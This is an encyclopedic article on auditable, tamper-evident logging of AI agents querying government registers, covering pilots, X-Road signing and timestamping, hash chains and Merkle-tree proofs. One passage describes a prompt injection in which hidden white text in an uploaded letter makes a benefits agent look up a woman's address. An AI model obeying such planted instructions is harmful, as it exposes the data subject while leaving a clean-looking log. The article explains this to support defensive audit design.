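# Auditable logging of AI agent access to government data systems

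## Government registers, access logs and what AI agents change

Auditable logging of AI agent access to government data systems means recording each query that an AI agent sends to an official database, in a form that an outsider can later check. The outsider may be an auditor, a court, a data protection authority or the person whose data was looked up. Public bodies already keep such records of their officials' queries. In 2026 several governments began to let AI agents make some of these queries, and people outside government began to use their own agents to query government systems. A record designed for human users leaves out much of what a reader needs to know about either kind of agent.

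### Registers and the parties to a query

A register is a public body's official database of, for example, residents, taxpayers, patients or land. Estonia's business register is a typical case. RIK, the state agency that develops and manages the register's portal, describes it on its page *e-Business Register Portal*. The register covers companies, non-profit organisations and foundations, and the portal also gives access to business bans, tax information and the names of companies' beneficial owners. A department of Tartu County Court processes the entries, so one body can be responsible for the data and another for the system.

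The register holder is the public body that keeps a register and answers queries to it. The requesting organisation is the body whose system sends the query. The data subject is the person the record is about, who normally takes no part in the exchange and may never learn that it happened.

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and calls other systems to complete a task. Using an agent adds two roles. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and the agent operator is the organisation that runs it. The same organisation may fill both roles, but a town that buys an agent as a service is only the principal.

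Existing permissions rarely specify an individual official or agent. In X-Road, the data exchange software that Estonia and Finland use, a register holder usually grants access to a particular information system, according to the European Commission's *X-Road*. The requesting organisation is responsible for knowing which official or agent used that system.

### What an access log is for

An access log records who consulted which data, when, and for what stated purpose. An official who may open the tax register for work can also open it to look up a neighbour, and access rules can't prevent this because both lookups use the same permission. One use of the log is to deter such misuse, because the official knows that someone may later ask about the entry.

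Logs also help settle disputes. Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim because of an income figure that the tax authority denies having supplied. Each side then needs evidence that the other cannot dismiss. In X-Road, both parties store their own evidence of the exchange, and the European Commission notes that the logs can serve as evidence in court.

Data subjects want to know which body looked at their data and why. An investigator reconstructing a breach needs far more detail, including exact times and failed access attempts, and may need to match logs from several organisations. A portal entry such as "municipality, benefit check" may therefore satisfy a citizen but be nearly useless to an investigator.

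### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. The same data always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different one. If the function is secure, nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. Someone who holds only the digest of last night's log can therefore detect whether the log was later changed.

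A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message, usually from its digest. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly this message. A trusted authority links the signature to a named organisation by issuing a certificate that confirms the public key belongs to that organisation.

A timestamp, in the technical sense, is an independent authority's signature on a digest of the data together with the time. It proves that the data existed by then, so nobody can write an entry in June and pass it off as one from March. The time a server writes into its own log doesn't prove this, because an administrator can change the server's clock.

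According to the European Commission, signatures and timestamps together guarantee "non-repudiation", which means that a sender cannot credibly deny having sent a message. This applies to the organisation whose key signed the message. The signature does not show whether an official, a fixed script or an AI agent caused the message to be sent.

### Agents inside and outside the state

In *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents*, Parazzoli and Monge (2026) distinguish agents deployed by a government from agents deployed "onto" it. A government that deploys its own agent controls the data flows and is responsible for the result. When a citizen uses an outside agent, the government cannot choose the model, see the prompt (the instructions the model received), or tell whether the citizen intended what the agent submitted.

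Ukraine's government has its own AI agent, Diia.AI, which launched on the country's public service portal in autumn 2025 and in the mobile app, as an open beta, on 14 May 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini model. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), a user can type a request for a residency certificate and receive it within minutes, and the agent also sends notices of traffic fines with a payment link. By March 2026, the portal version had more than 200,000 users and had delivered over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026), so most conversations probably ended without a document. The mobile version spread faster. The ministry counted 3 million users in its first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens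 in Its First Month* (2026).

Germany tested agents closer to the daily work of a benefits office. Nine start-ups and 19 municipalities ran 20 pilots from March to May 2026. The subjects included housing assistance and long-term care, according to *Agentic AI Hub*, a summary by DigitalService, the federal government's digital unit. The federal digital ministry published the results in *Deutschland kann KI*, which describes the municipality as the operator with final responsibility for the use of data and reports that human caseworkers made every decision. The housing benefit pilot also kept a mandatory check by two people.

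In the German pilots, staff generally used PDF exports and shared folders rather than live register queries, because specialist systems often lacked usable interfaces. This is poor for logging because the source system can record that an official exported a file, but cannot record what an agent later read in it or how often.

There is less evidence of agents from outside government. *Estonia AI Kit*, a toolkit on the code-sharing site GitHub, connects AI models to Estonian services and includes a working tool for declarations to the Tax and Customs Board. The tool authenticates with Smart-ID, an app people use to identify themselves online. An agent using the tool logs in as the person, so the board's log may well contain the person's name and nothing about the software.

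*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable secondary sources attributed to AI. Some German social courts, for instance, attributed a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. In 87% of the cases, language models had made it easy to produce sophisticated text, and people almost always handled the rest of the process by hand. Agents that navigate government websites on their own were "not yet evident".

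That finding is weaker than it looks, because most cases entered the collection after someone noticed odd submissions. Schmitz and colleagues point out that what an agent enters in a structured form may look identical to what a human enters. Register queries are highly structured, so agents could already be sending them unnoticed. Agents do face a practical barrier, though. Parazzoli and Monge cite a World Bank-led benchmark of 166 countries. In every country, AI systems could describe public services better than agents could reach them.

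In September 2026 Jonathon Thorpe, deputy chief executive of Services Australia, which pays the country's benefits, said the "plumbing" for agent identity did not yet exist for citizens, as Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026) reports. Estonia has begun to build some of this infrastructure. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) announced identity codes for agents. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a state-funded project on how public bodies should verify outside agents. The project runs until April 2028 on a budget of 1 million euros.

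### What changes when an agent asks

A fictional municipal benefits office uses an AI agent to check 1,000 applications for housing support every night. For each application, the agent queries the population register for who lives at the address, the tax register for income, and the property register for whether the applicant owns a home, making 3,000 queries in total. Caseworkers read the findings in the morning and decide on the applications. The office is the requesting organisation and the principal. The contractor that runs the agent is the agent operator, and each register has a different register holder.

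At 3,000 queries in an eight-hour night, the agent makes about one query every ten seconds and, if it runs every night, about 1.1 million a year. A reviewer spending one minute on each entry would need 50 hours to check a single night's log. A supervisor skimming the log of an official who opens forty files a day may notice the one that belongs to no case. The same stray look-up is harder to spot in the agent's log, among thousands of entries with the same sender and stated purpose. Thorpe named "machine speed assurance" as an unsolved problem even for agents that an agency runs itself.

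The agent may also delegate work to other agents. Mark Sawade, chief information officer of the Australian Taxation Office, expects a taxpayer's personal agent to talk to "one or more other agents" across government. Suppose the benefits agent hands the income check to a sub-agent run by another company. The tax register then receives the query from the sub-agent. Unless every agent in the chain passes on the principal's name and the limits of the task, the audit trail stops at an intermediary. The second Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents, but describes practice for multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research.

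A conventional batch program sends queries that a programmer wrote, so an auditor can read the code to see which queries it would have sent. An agent chooses each query based on the last answer. If the population register lists an adult whom the application does not mention, the agent may go on to look up that adult's income. The rules on household income may or may not justify that query, but no official considered this before the agent sent it. BMDS describes the most autonomous systems in its pilots as able to detect a fault, work around it and change how they pursue the goal on their own. The reason for a particular query may then exist only in the agent's working text, which can be very long. One pilot system processed 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per application.

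In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will process, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. For example, an applicant to the benefits office could upload a letter with a line in white type instructing the agent to fetch a certain woman's current address. The population register would then receive a query from an authorised organisation, with a valid signature and an ordinary purpose. The register holder would have no reason to refuse it, and the log entry would be accurate in every field. An investigator would need the letter as well as the log to find the cause.

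Finally, nobody can dismiss or prosecute an agent, so the threat that keeps an official from looking up a neighbour does not deter it. Logs deter misuse by agents only if an entry leads to a person or organisation that can be penalised, such as the person who configured the agent or the contractor that runs it. Thorpe asked whether agents belong on organisational charts and who is responsible for deploying them. One principle of the Estonian Information System Authority's project is that actions must be traceable to responsible people and organisations.

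### Four questions for the record

A later reader should be able to answer four questions from the record of a query:

1. Who asked, and with what authority?
2. What did they ask, and what did the register return?
3. Has anyone altered the record?
4. Is anything missing from it?

Liivak (2026), in *Why agent-compatible digital public infrastructure is the next investment governments cannot defer*, proposes a different set of four questions: who is acting, on whose behalf, under what authority, and who is accountable. Liivak works for Nortal, a company that helps governments build such infrastructure. All four concern the actor, so they fall under the question of who asked. A full answer for one of the benefits office's queries would name the agent, the contractor, the office and the application that prompted the check, and state what the agent was free to do. The Estonian Information System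 Authority distinguishes between retrieving information, performing an action, and obtaining a person's approval or signature. It warns that permission to retrieve information should not automatically imply permission to perform an action.

A log entry that records only that a query took place does not show whether the tax register returned an income of 1,400 euros or 14,000. But a log that stores every answer in full becomes a partial copy of three registers. One compromise is to store a cryptographic digest of each answer, which can later confirm a disputed answer if one of the parties kept the original.

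A log is tamper-evident if a reader can detect later changes to its entries, even if nothing prevents those changes. Hashes and signatures make this possible only if someone other than the log's keeper holds a digest or a signed copy. Otherwise, the keeper can rewrite an entry and compute a new digest to match.

Completeness, meaning that the log contains every relevant event, is harder to verify. An unlogged query leaves no entry to check, and every signature in the remaining log will still be valid. The benefits office could try counting entries, since 1,000 applications checked against three registers should produce 3,000, and the register holders' own totals should match. But an agent that chooses its queries as it goes may skip the property register for an applicant whose income is already too high, or repeat a query after a timeout. If that night's log has 2,990 entries, it could be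 complete, or someone could have removed ten.

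## Log structures that expose alteration and deletion

If someone deletes ten rows from an ordinary database table, the remaining rows look the same. A tamper-evident log links its entries mathematically, so a later check fails if an entry is missing or altered. The simplest design is a chain of hashes, but an insider can rebuild it. Later designs add secret keys that the logging machine erases, trees that let a reader check one entry with little computation, and outside witnesses who hold signed digests of the log.

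### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the digest of each entry also covers the digest of the entry before it. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the entries and H is a hash function, the keeper of the log computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

starting from a fixed value h₀. Suppose the tax register logs the benefits agent's 1,000 income queries in one night, and an insider later changes entry 400. The stored h₄₀₀ no longer matches the entry. If the insider replaces h₄₀₀ as well, then h₄₀₁ no longer matches, and so on up the chain. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

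The insider can, however, recompute all 601 digests from entry 400 to entry 1,000. Hash functions use no secret, so anyone with the entries can do this, and a laptop needs less than a second. Every link in the new chain is valid, but if the tax register sends h₁₀₀₀ to the national audit office each morning, the new chain will end in a different value from the one the audit office holds. This value, typically 32 bytes long, covers all of the night's entries, and the audit office does not have to see any of them.

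The last entry in a hash chain is the weakest point because no later digest depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a logging system for AI agents and edited a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain exposed the edit at nine of them and missed only the edit to the final entry. Deletions gave the same result. These figures assume that the attacker does not recompute the later links. An attacker who did would have escaped detection at the other nine positions too.

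### Keys that change after every entry

A secret key makes it harder to rebuild the chain. The logging machine uses the key to compute a short tag for each entry, called a message authentication code (MAC), and the same key is needed to check the tag. Someone without the key cannot produce valid tags for altered entries. But the machine needs the key to write new entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key and can retag the whole log.

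In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed that the logging machine should change its key regularly and erase the old one. Stealing the current key then does not help an attacker with anything that older keys protected. This property is called forward security, and *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) addresses the general problem.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, combined changing keys with a hash chain. Their scheme has a logging machine that an intruder might take over and a trusted machine elsewhere that checks the log. Both know the first key, A₀. An earlier version by Schneier and Kelsey, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives these steps for entry j:

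Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, E(Dⱼ), Wⱼ)

Zⱼ = MAC of Yⱼ under the key Aⱼ

Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ)

Dⱼ is the entry's content, E(Dⱼ) is that content encrypted, and Wⱼ is a code for the entry's type. Yⱼ is the link in the hash chain and Zⱼ is the tag. The machine erases Aⱼ as soon as it has computed Aⱼ₊₁.

An intruder who breaks in just after entry 700 finds the key A₇₀₁. Forging entry 400 requires A₄₀₀, so the intruder would have to run the hash function backwards 301 times, and running a secure hash function backwards even once is infeasible. The trusted machine holds A₀, so it can apply the function 400 times to get A₄₀₀ and check the tag. Schneier and Kelsey note that an intruder who arrives after the logging machine has written a tag, but before it has erased the key, can still forge that one entry.

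The scheme also controls who can read the log. The logging machine derives the encryption key for each entry from Aⱼ and the entry type Wⱼ, so the trusted machine can give an auditor the keys for some types of entry and withhold the rest. The agency running a tax register could let an outside auditor read the entries on automated queries but not those on its own staff.

No key protects the entries that the machine writes after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what it writes. Anyone who knows A₀ can compute every later key, so the party that checks the log could also forge it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that an auditor can check entries without being able to create them.

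For government registers, the more serious limitation is that forward security works only if the log's keeper is honest until the break-in. A register holder that plans from the start to rewrite its log can keep a copy of A₀.

### Cutting off the end of the log

Changing the keys does not fully protect the newest entries. Ma and Tsudik named this problem the truncation attack in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. An intruder who gains control after entry 700 might want to delete entries 651 to 700, which record the break-in. Deleting them requires no old keys. The remaining entries keep their valid tags, so the shortened log passes every check. The trusted machine can detect the deletion only if it already has a record that the log reached entry 700.

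In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine ends each log with a closing entry, which offers some defence against truncation. An intruder who cuts the log back to entry 650 cannot add a valid closing entry, or any other new entry, because that would require the erased key A₆₅₁. The shortened log therefore has to look as if logging stopped unexpectedly, perhaps because the machine crashed. This would be suspicious in a log that closes every morning, but a log that stays open for months could lack a closing entry for much longer without raising suspicion.

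Ma and Tsudik also found a weakness in checks on a log that is still open. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, a verifier without the keys sends only the latest link and tag to the trusted machine. An intruder can edit old entries, recompute the chain and tag the newest link with the stolen current key. The old tags no longer match the edited entries, but nobody discovers this until the trusted machine receives the log and checks each tag.

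Their remedy for truncation is to merge all the tags into one running tag and erase the individual ones. A simple way to merge them is the XOR operation, written ⊕, which combines two strings bit by bit:

Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ (MAC of rᵢ under the key Aᵢ)

To cut the log back to entry 650, the intruder needs T₆₅₀. The machine has already overwritten it, and recomputing it would require erased keys. However, a failed check shows that someone changed the log but not where.

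*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) describes Nitro, a system that periodically saves the running tag so that an auditor can find the last point at which the log was intact. Nitro encrypts each saved tag. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted, so an intruder could delete recent entries, restore an old tag and pass the check every time.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

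Checking one entry in a hash chain is expensive. A citizen who has the digest h₁₀₀₀ and wants to confirm entry 400 needs all 600 later entries, or at least their digests. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that the citizen needs only a few of them. For a log of four entries, the keeper first hashes each entry:

a = H(r₁), b = H(r₂), c = H(r₃), d = H(r₄)

The keeper then hashes the results in pairs, and hashes the two pairs together to get the root:

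ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d), root = H(ab, cd)

Changing any entry changes the root. An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. Suppose the citizen has the entry r₃ and the root. The keeper sends the hashes d and ab. The citizen hashes r₃ to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the root. If the entry is not in the log, the keeper cannot find hashes that produce the root. The citizen cannot read the other three entries from the hashes.

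Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels holds 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a hash chain of the same length, a proof for a randomly chosen entry would need half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes. The benefits agent's 1.1 million queries a year slightly exceed 2²⁰, so the proof for one of them could need a 21st hash.

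A consistency proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose yesterday's log had the first three entries, with the root H(ab, c). The keeper sends an auditor the hashes ab, c and d, without the entries themselves. The auditor combines ab and c to check yesterday's root, then computes H(ab, H(c, d)) to check today's. Both calculations use the same ab and c, so the first three entries cannot have changed.

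Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, developed both kinds of proof for logs kept by an untrusted party. In their test with 80 million entries, an inclusion proof took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The proof was larger than the minimum partly because each node in their tree also stored 20 bytes of searchable information.

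Each node in the tree stores a summary of the entries below it, such as whether any of them has a certain flag, so a reader can check that search results are complete. When the log's keeper answers a search for flagged entries and skips a branch, the keeper must show that the branch's summary contains no flag. The keeper of a tax register's log could use this to prove that an auditor had received every logged query from a particular agent. The keeper must decide which attributes to summarise when starting the log, and mislabelled entries will still be missing from the results.

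The same summaries allow a keeper to delete old entries and prove that it deleted only those it was supposed to. Crosby and Wallach simulated deleting everything except the entries from one computer, which removed 98% of the entries and 95% of the tree. The method would suit registers that must delete log entries after a fixed period, but any audit that depends on part of the tree must take place before that part is deleted.

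### Different logs for different readers

In a split-view attack, a dishonest keeper maintains two trees and shows them to different readers. Suppose someone at the tax register looks up a politician's income. The keeper could show the internal auditor a log that includes this query and the politician a log that omits it. Each log has its own root, and the keeper can produce valid inclusion and consistency proofs for both, so neither reader can detect the attack alone.

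Readers can detect a log keeper who shows them different histories by comparing checkpoints. A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's root and its number of entries. If two readers, such as an auditor and a politician, hold checkpoints for the same number of entries with different roots, the keeper has signed two incompatible histories and cannot deny it. *Fortress* (2026) describes this standard of security as eventual detection, meaning that either all readers see the same log or honest readers eventually find out that they don't. The usual ways to achieve this are a public bulletin board or "gossip", in which readers pass checkpoints to each other. Crosby and Wallach also mention printing the digest in a newspaper.

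A few independent organisations can act as witnesses for a tax register's log, which is more practical than relying on citizens, who are unlikely to exchange checkpoints. Each witness stores the last checkpoint it signed. When a new one arrives, the witness uses a consistency proof to check that the new log contains the old one, checks that the new log is longer, and then signs the new root and size, as described in *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026). Readers accept only checkpoints with enough of these signatures. A data protection authority could witness a health register's log without seeing any entry in it.

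*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) notes that this defence fails if the witnesses collude. The number that must collude depends on how many signatures a reader requires. With five witnesses and a minimum of three signatures, any two accepted checkpoints share at least one witness, so the keeper needs only one dishonest witness to sign both versions. With a minimum of four signatures, any two checkpoints share at least three witnesses, so the keeper needs at least three dishonest ones. The drawback of the stricter rule is that the log cannot issue an accepted checkpoint while two witnesses are offline.

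The keeper can change the newest entries until the witnesses sign. The benefits agent makes about 360 queries an hour across the three registers. If a contractor logs all of them together and the witnesses sign once an hour, up to about 360 entries are unprotected at any time.

Receipts can help expose entries that a log accepts but never adds. Certificate Transparency, which all major browsers support, uses public logs to expose fraudulent website certificates. When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log returns a receipt, which is a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically 24 hours. If a dishonest log operator never adds it, anyone who holds the receipt can expose this by requesting an inclusion proof, which the log will be unable to supply.

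*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) used a program that searches security protocols for attacks to test whether Certificate Transparency can always identify who cheated. The basic version can do this only if the log is honest. Adding gossip, in which participants compare the roots they received from the log, does not remove that condition, but auditing the log's signed promises to include entries does. This makes sense because a log that omits an entry from every view gives everyone the same root, so comparing roots does not reveal the omission.

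Auditing promises is awkward on the web because a browser that requests an inclusion proof reveals to the log which website its user is visiting. Treitz found no major browser that requests these proofs itself. Google instead audits promises that it receives from Chrome users who have opted in. Registers are easier to audit. The register has already received the benefits office's queries, so the office reveals nothing new by checking every receipt against the register's log the next day.

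### Using a public blockchain

A public blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain, that anyone can read and that no single organisation can easily rewrite. A register can publish its checkpoints there instead of relying on chosen witnesses. Agent Flight Recorder does this by grouping entries into batches, building a Merkle tree for each batch, and publishing a 32-byte digest that also covers the previous batch. The log entries themselves stay on the keeper's system. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, comparison with the published digests exposed all ten forked logs, while the hash chain and Merkle trees alone exposed none.

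The cost depends heavily on which blockchain the keeper uses. For 100,000 entries in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a "layer 2" network, which handles transactions separately and records them on Ethereum in bulk. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed typical fees and a price of $2,500 per unit of Ethereum's currency, so actual costs would vary with both.

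At these prices, recording a year of the benefits agent's queries would cost about $75,000 on Ethereum and $25 on the layer 2 network. Publishing one digest a night would cost around $2,500 a year on Ethereum and less than a dollar on layer 2, but the keeper could then alter any entries made since the previous digest, because no one else would yet hold a digest of them.

If the keeper loses the log entries, a published digest proves only that some log existed. Readers need a reliable way to know which digests belong to which register, and someone has to check that the keeper publishes on time. Some layer 2 networks also depend on a single operator to order transactions.

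Private blockchains, which only approved organisations can run, avoid the fees charged on public blockchains. However, according to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), they need several participating computers and add a delay while those computers agree on each block.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain mainly for disputes between parties that have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. Most registers within one country fit this last case because they already answer to an audit office and a data protection authority, either of which could act as a witness. A blockchain is more useful when two states exchange data and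 neither accepts the other's institutions as neutral.

### Speed and storage

Even the older systems are fast enough for a single agent. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype added 1,750 entries a second on one processor core and signed each one. Signing took 83% of the time, and moving it to other processors raised the rate to 10,500 entries a second. They estimated that signing once every 16 entries would allow about 17,000 a second on one core. X-Road also signs messages in batches.

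The prototype's tree took up 13.6 gigabytes for a log of 14.0 gigabytes, almost doubling the storage needed. The prototype could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent entries still in memory, but only 32 a second for entries scattered across the disk. The slower rate would matter for a portal where citizens check old entries, although modern storage handles scattered reads much better than the disks of 2009.

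Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 48 microseconds to record an entry with all its protections, most of it spent on the hash chain. About one entry in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the system had to close a batch and sign the digest for publication. Even this delay would normally be hard to notice next to the time taken to query a register over a network. Each entry used 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log.

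Logs of a computer's internal operations are more demanding because a busy machine can produce huge numbers of events. Zhao and colleagues tested several systems under extreme load and measured how many entries they lost:

| System | Tamper-evident | Entries lost in seven stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit | no | 0% to 5% |
| eAudit with tags added | yes | 10% to 52% |
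| Nitro | yes | 0% to 2% |

Adding cryptography to an existing fast logger made it lose up to half its entries. Nitro avoids this by giving each processor core its own key and running tag, so that the cores can work in parallel. It also stores entries much more compactly, averaging 24 bytes each in one test, compared with 850 for the standard Linux logger. A contractor would need a system like this to log all activity on the computer running the benefits agent, including file access and network connections, but not to log the register queries alone.

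The strictest rule is to save each entry permanently before the system answers the request. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured a service that follows this rule when it approves or blocks actions by AI agents. On a laptop, one customer's log could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second while keeping 99% of response times within half a second. That is about 5 million decisions a day, far more than one municipality needs.

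A large national register might reach the limit, because each entry in a chain has to wait for the one before it. Separate chains ease the problem, and four customers with a chain each handled about 3.1 times as many decisions in total as one customer with one chain. A register could keep a chain for each requesting organisation, but its witnesses would then have to follow many sets of checkpoints.

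### Events that nobody wrote down

None of these structures ensures that a log is complete. Shaw demonstrated this by setting a database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, then crashing it. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that the client had already received. Every hash chain still passed its check, because the missing entries were the newest ones and the remaining links were intact. When the database was set to save entries before confirming them, no decisions were lost.

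Numbering the entries does not reveal deliberate omissions, because the keeper assigns the numbers as it writes and leaves no gap when it omits an event. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals because an agent's action may bypass the recorder. Crosby and Wallach's proofs likewise protect an entry only after someone has correctly submitted it.

In the benefits office's log of 2,990 entries, removal and omission would therefore look different to an auditor. If the log had 3,000 entries when the witnesses signed it and someone then removed ten, the keeper could not produce a valid consistency proof. But if ten queries never reached the log, the tree of 2,990 entries would be correct and every honest witness would sign it. The auditor could find the missing queries only in records someone else kept, such as the registers' own logs or receipts, so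 it matters which party writes the log.

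## How X-Road signs, timestamps and stores each query

In X-Road, the requesting organisation signs each query, the register holder signs the answer, and each logs both messages. Estonia launched the system in December 2001 to connect state databases that different bodies had built separately, and the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS) now develops the software. Willemson and Ansper write in *A Secure and Scalable Infrastructure for Inter-Organizational Data Exchange and eGovernment Applications* that one of the original requirements was that whoever received data from a register could prove where it came from.

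### One query, there and back

Suppose the municipal benefits agent needs an applicant's income. The agent passes its request to the office's information system, which sends it to the office's security server, the X-Road gateway that signs, verifies, encrypts and logs the organisation's messages. The tax authority has its own security server in front of the tax register.

The request names the service and the organisation that is asking, and carries a unique identifier. The office can also use optional fields to name the official, the case and any third party it represents. X-Road's *Message Protocol for REST* requires the security server to remove or replace the "User-Agent" header, in which web software usually identifies itself, because it could reveal details of the office's internal computers. If an AI agent gave its name only in that header, the tax authority would not receive the name.

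The office's security server signs the request with the office's signing key. According to NIIS's *X-Road Security Architecture* (2019), a certification authority issues a signing certificate to each organisation and a separate authentication certificate to each security server. The two servers use their authentication certificates to open an encrypted connection, and the request travels directly between them. The X-Road operator runs a central server that distributes the list of members and trusted certification authorities, but no messages pass through it.

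The tax authority's security server verifies the signature and checks whether the office may use this service. It logs the request and forwards it to the register. When the register returns an income of 1,400 euros, the security server adds a digest of the request to the response, signs the response with the tax authority's key and sends it back. The office's server verifies the signature and the digest, logs the response and passes it to the office's system.

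The digest in the response is called the request hash:

SHA-512(SHA-512(headers) + SHA-512(body))

SHA-512 is a hash function with a 64-byte output, and the plus sign means the server joins the two digests end to end. If the request has no body, the server hashes only the headers.

The request hash ties an answer to its question. Suppose the agent asks about two applicants within a few seconds and each answer contains only an amount. Without the hash, the office would hold two validly signed answers and could assign either amount to either applicant. The tax authority's signature covers both the amount and the request hash, so a swapped pair fails the check. The register's system cannot choose the hash, because the security server overwrites anything in that field. If the agent repeats a query after a timeout, the new request normally has a new identifier and therefore a different hash, so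 a reader can tell which attempt an answer belongs to.

Over a full night, the office signs 3,000 requests and the three register holders sign 1,000 responses each.

### From linked logs to signed batches

In the early version of X-Road, each organisation kept the messages it received in a hash chain. A central agency timestamped the latest hash at intervals, so nobody could rewrite older entries undetected. The agency also certified everyone's signing keys. This design worked for 590,337 queries in 2003, as reported by Willemson and Ansper, and for about 40 million in 2007.

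The signatures had an uncertain legal status, however. X-Road used its own certification authority and kept the signing keys in ordinary software, so its signatures did not count as "qualified" under Estonia's Digital Signatures Act. Nobody had disputed an X-Road signature in court. To remove the grounds for such a dispute, *High-Performance Qualified Digital Signatures for X-Road* (Ansper, Buldas and colleagues, 2013) proposed moving the keys into protected hardware and adopting the standard certificate checks and timestamps that the national ID card system used.

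That system was far too small for the job. Estonia's ID cards had produced about 112 million signatures in 11 years. X-Road handled 240 million queries in 2011 alone, and each needed one signature on the question and another on the answer. Large organisations could buy fast signing hardware, but this was too expensive for most smaller ones, which would have to use chip cards or USB tokens. One typical card took 1.23 seconds to produce a signature with a 2,048-bit key. At its busiest in April 2013, the national prescription centre processed about 14 messages a second. A card signing each of them would have been about 17 times too slow.

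Ansper and colleagues solved this by signing many messages at once. The security server hashes each waiting message, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and signs only the root. It sends each message with the signed root and the few hashes that connect the message to the root, as in an inclusion proof. One batch can contain messages to different recipients, who cannot read each other's messages from the hashes.

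A similar system in Azerbaijan used a simpler method that attached the complete list of hashes to every message. For a batch of 1,024 messages with 32-byte hashes, the list adds 32 kilobytes to each message. A hash tree adds ten hashes, or 320 bytes. Ansper and colleagues calculated that a modest processor could compute 370,000 hashes a second. A card producing one signature a second could then sign almost 12 megabytes of messages per second, about as much as the connections between security servers could carry. They based this estimate on published processor speeds and left benchmarks for later.

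### Certificate checks and timestamps

A valid signature proves little if the organisation had already reported its key stolen. X-Road therefore stores a certificate status response and a timestamp with each signature. The response, which comes from the certification authority, confirms that the certificate was valid during a certain period, and the timestamp shows that the signature existed within that period.

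In the 2013 design, the sender's security server fetches a status response from the authority in advance and attaches it to every message until the response expires, perhaps after a couple of hours. Receivers do not have to contact the authority. Requesting a new response for every message would delay each query and overload the authority's service, and any failure of that service would stop all of X-Road.

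The drawback is that cancelling a key takes effect more slowly. If the office reports its key stolen at 01:00, a thief who also has the latest status response may be able to send acceptable queries until that response expires. The X-Road operator can limit this risk by setting a short maximum lifetime for the responses, and can block a compromised security server centrally.

Ansper and colleagues made the receiver responsible for obtaining the timestamp because the receiver may later have to justify acting on the message. For example, an office that refuses a claim because of an income figure needs proof that the figure came from the tax authority. The status response stays valid for a while, so the receiver does not have to obtain the timestamp immediately. It can collect many messages and have them timestamped together, using the same kind of tree as for signatures.

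In the current version, each security server obtains timestamps for both incoming and outgoing messages, according to NIIS's *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road?* One query therefore involves four timestamps, one for the request and one for the response at each end. By default, a server timestamps all new messages in a batch once a minute. The office's server needs about 480 timestamps for the agent's eight hours of overnight work, compared with 6,000 if it timestamped every message separately. An administrator can choose separate timestamps if a security policy requires them, but then a message fails if it can't be timestamped.

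If the timestamping service is unavailable, the security server retries once a minute and keeps processing messages for up to four hours by default, then stops. When the service returns, the server timestamps everything it missed. NIIS warns that the age of a timestamp may affect its value as evidence. Suppose the agent looks up an applicant's income at 01:00 during an outage, the applicant withdraws the claim at 03:00, and the timestamp arrives at 04:30. The timestamp cannot prove that the look-up came before the withdrawal, though the servers' own clocks would suggest it.

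### What remains on the servers

The main settings have these defaults:

| Setting | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between timestamps | one minute | X-Road operator |
| Tolerated timestamping failure | four hours | server administrator |
| Copying of log records to archive files | every six hours | server administrator |
| Deletion of archived records from the database | after 30 days | server administrator |
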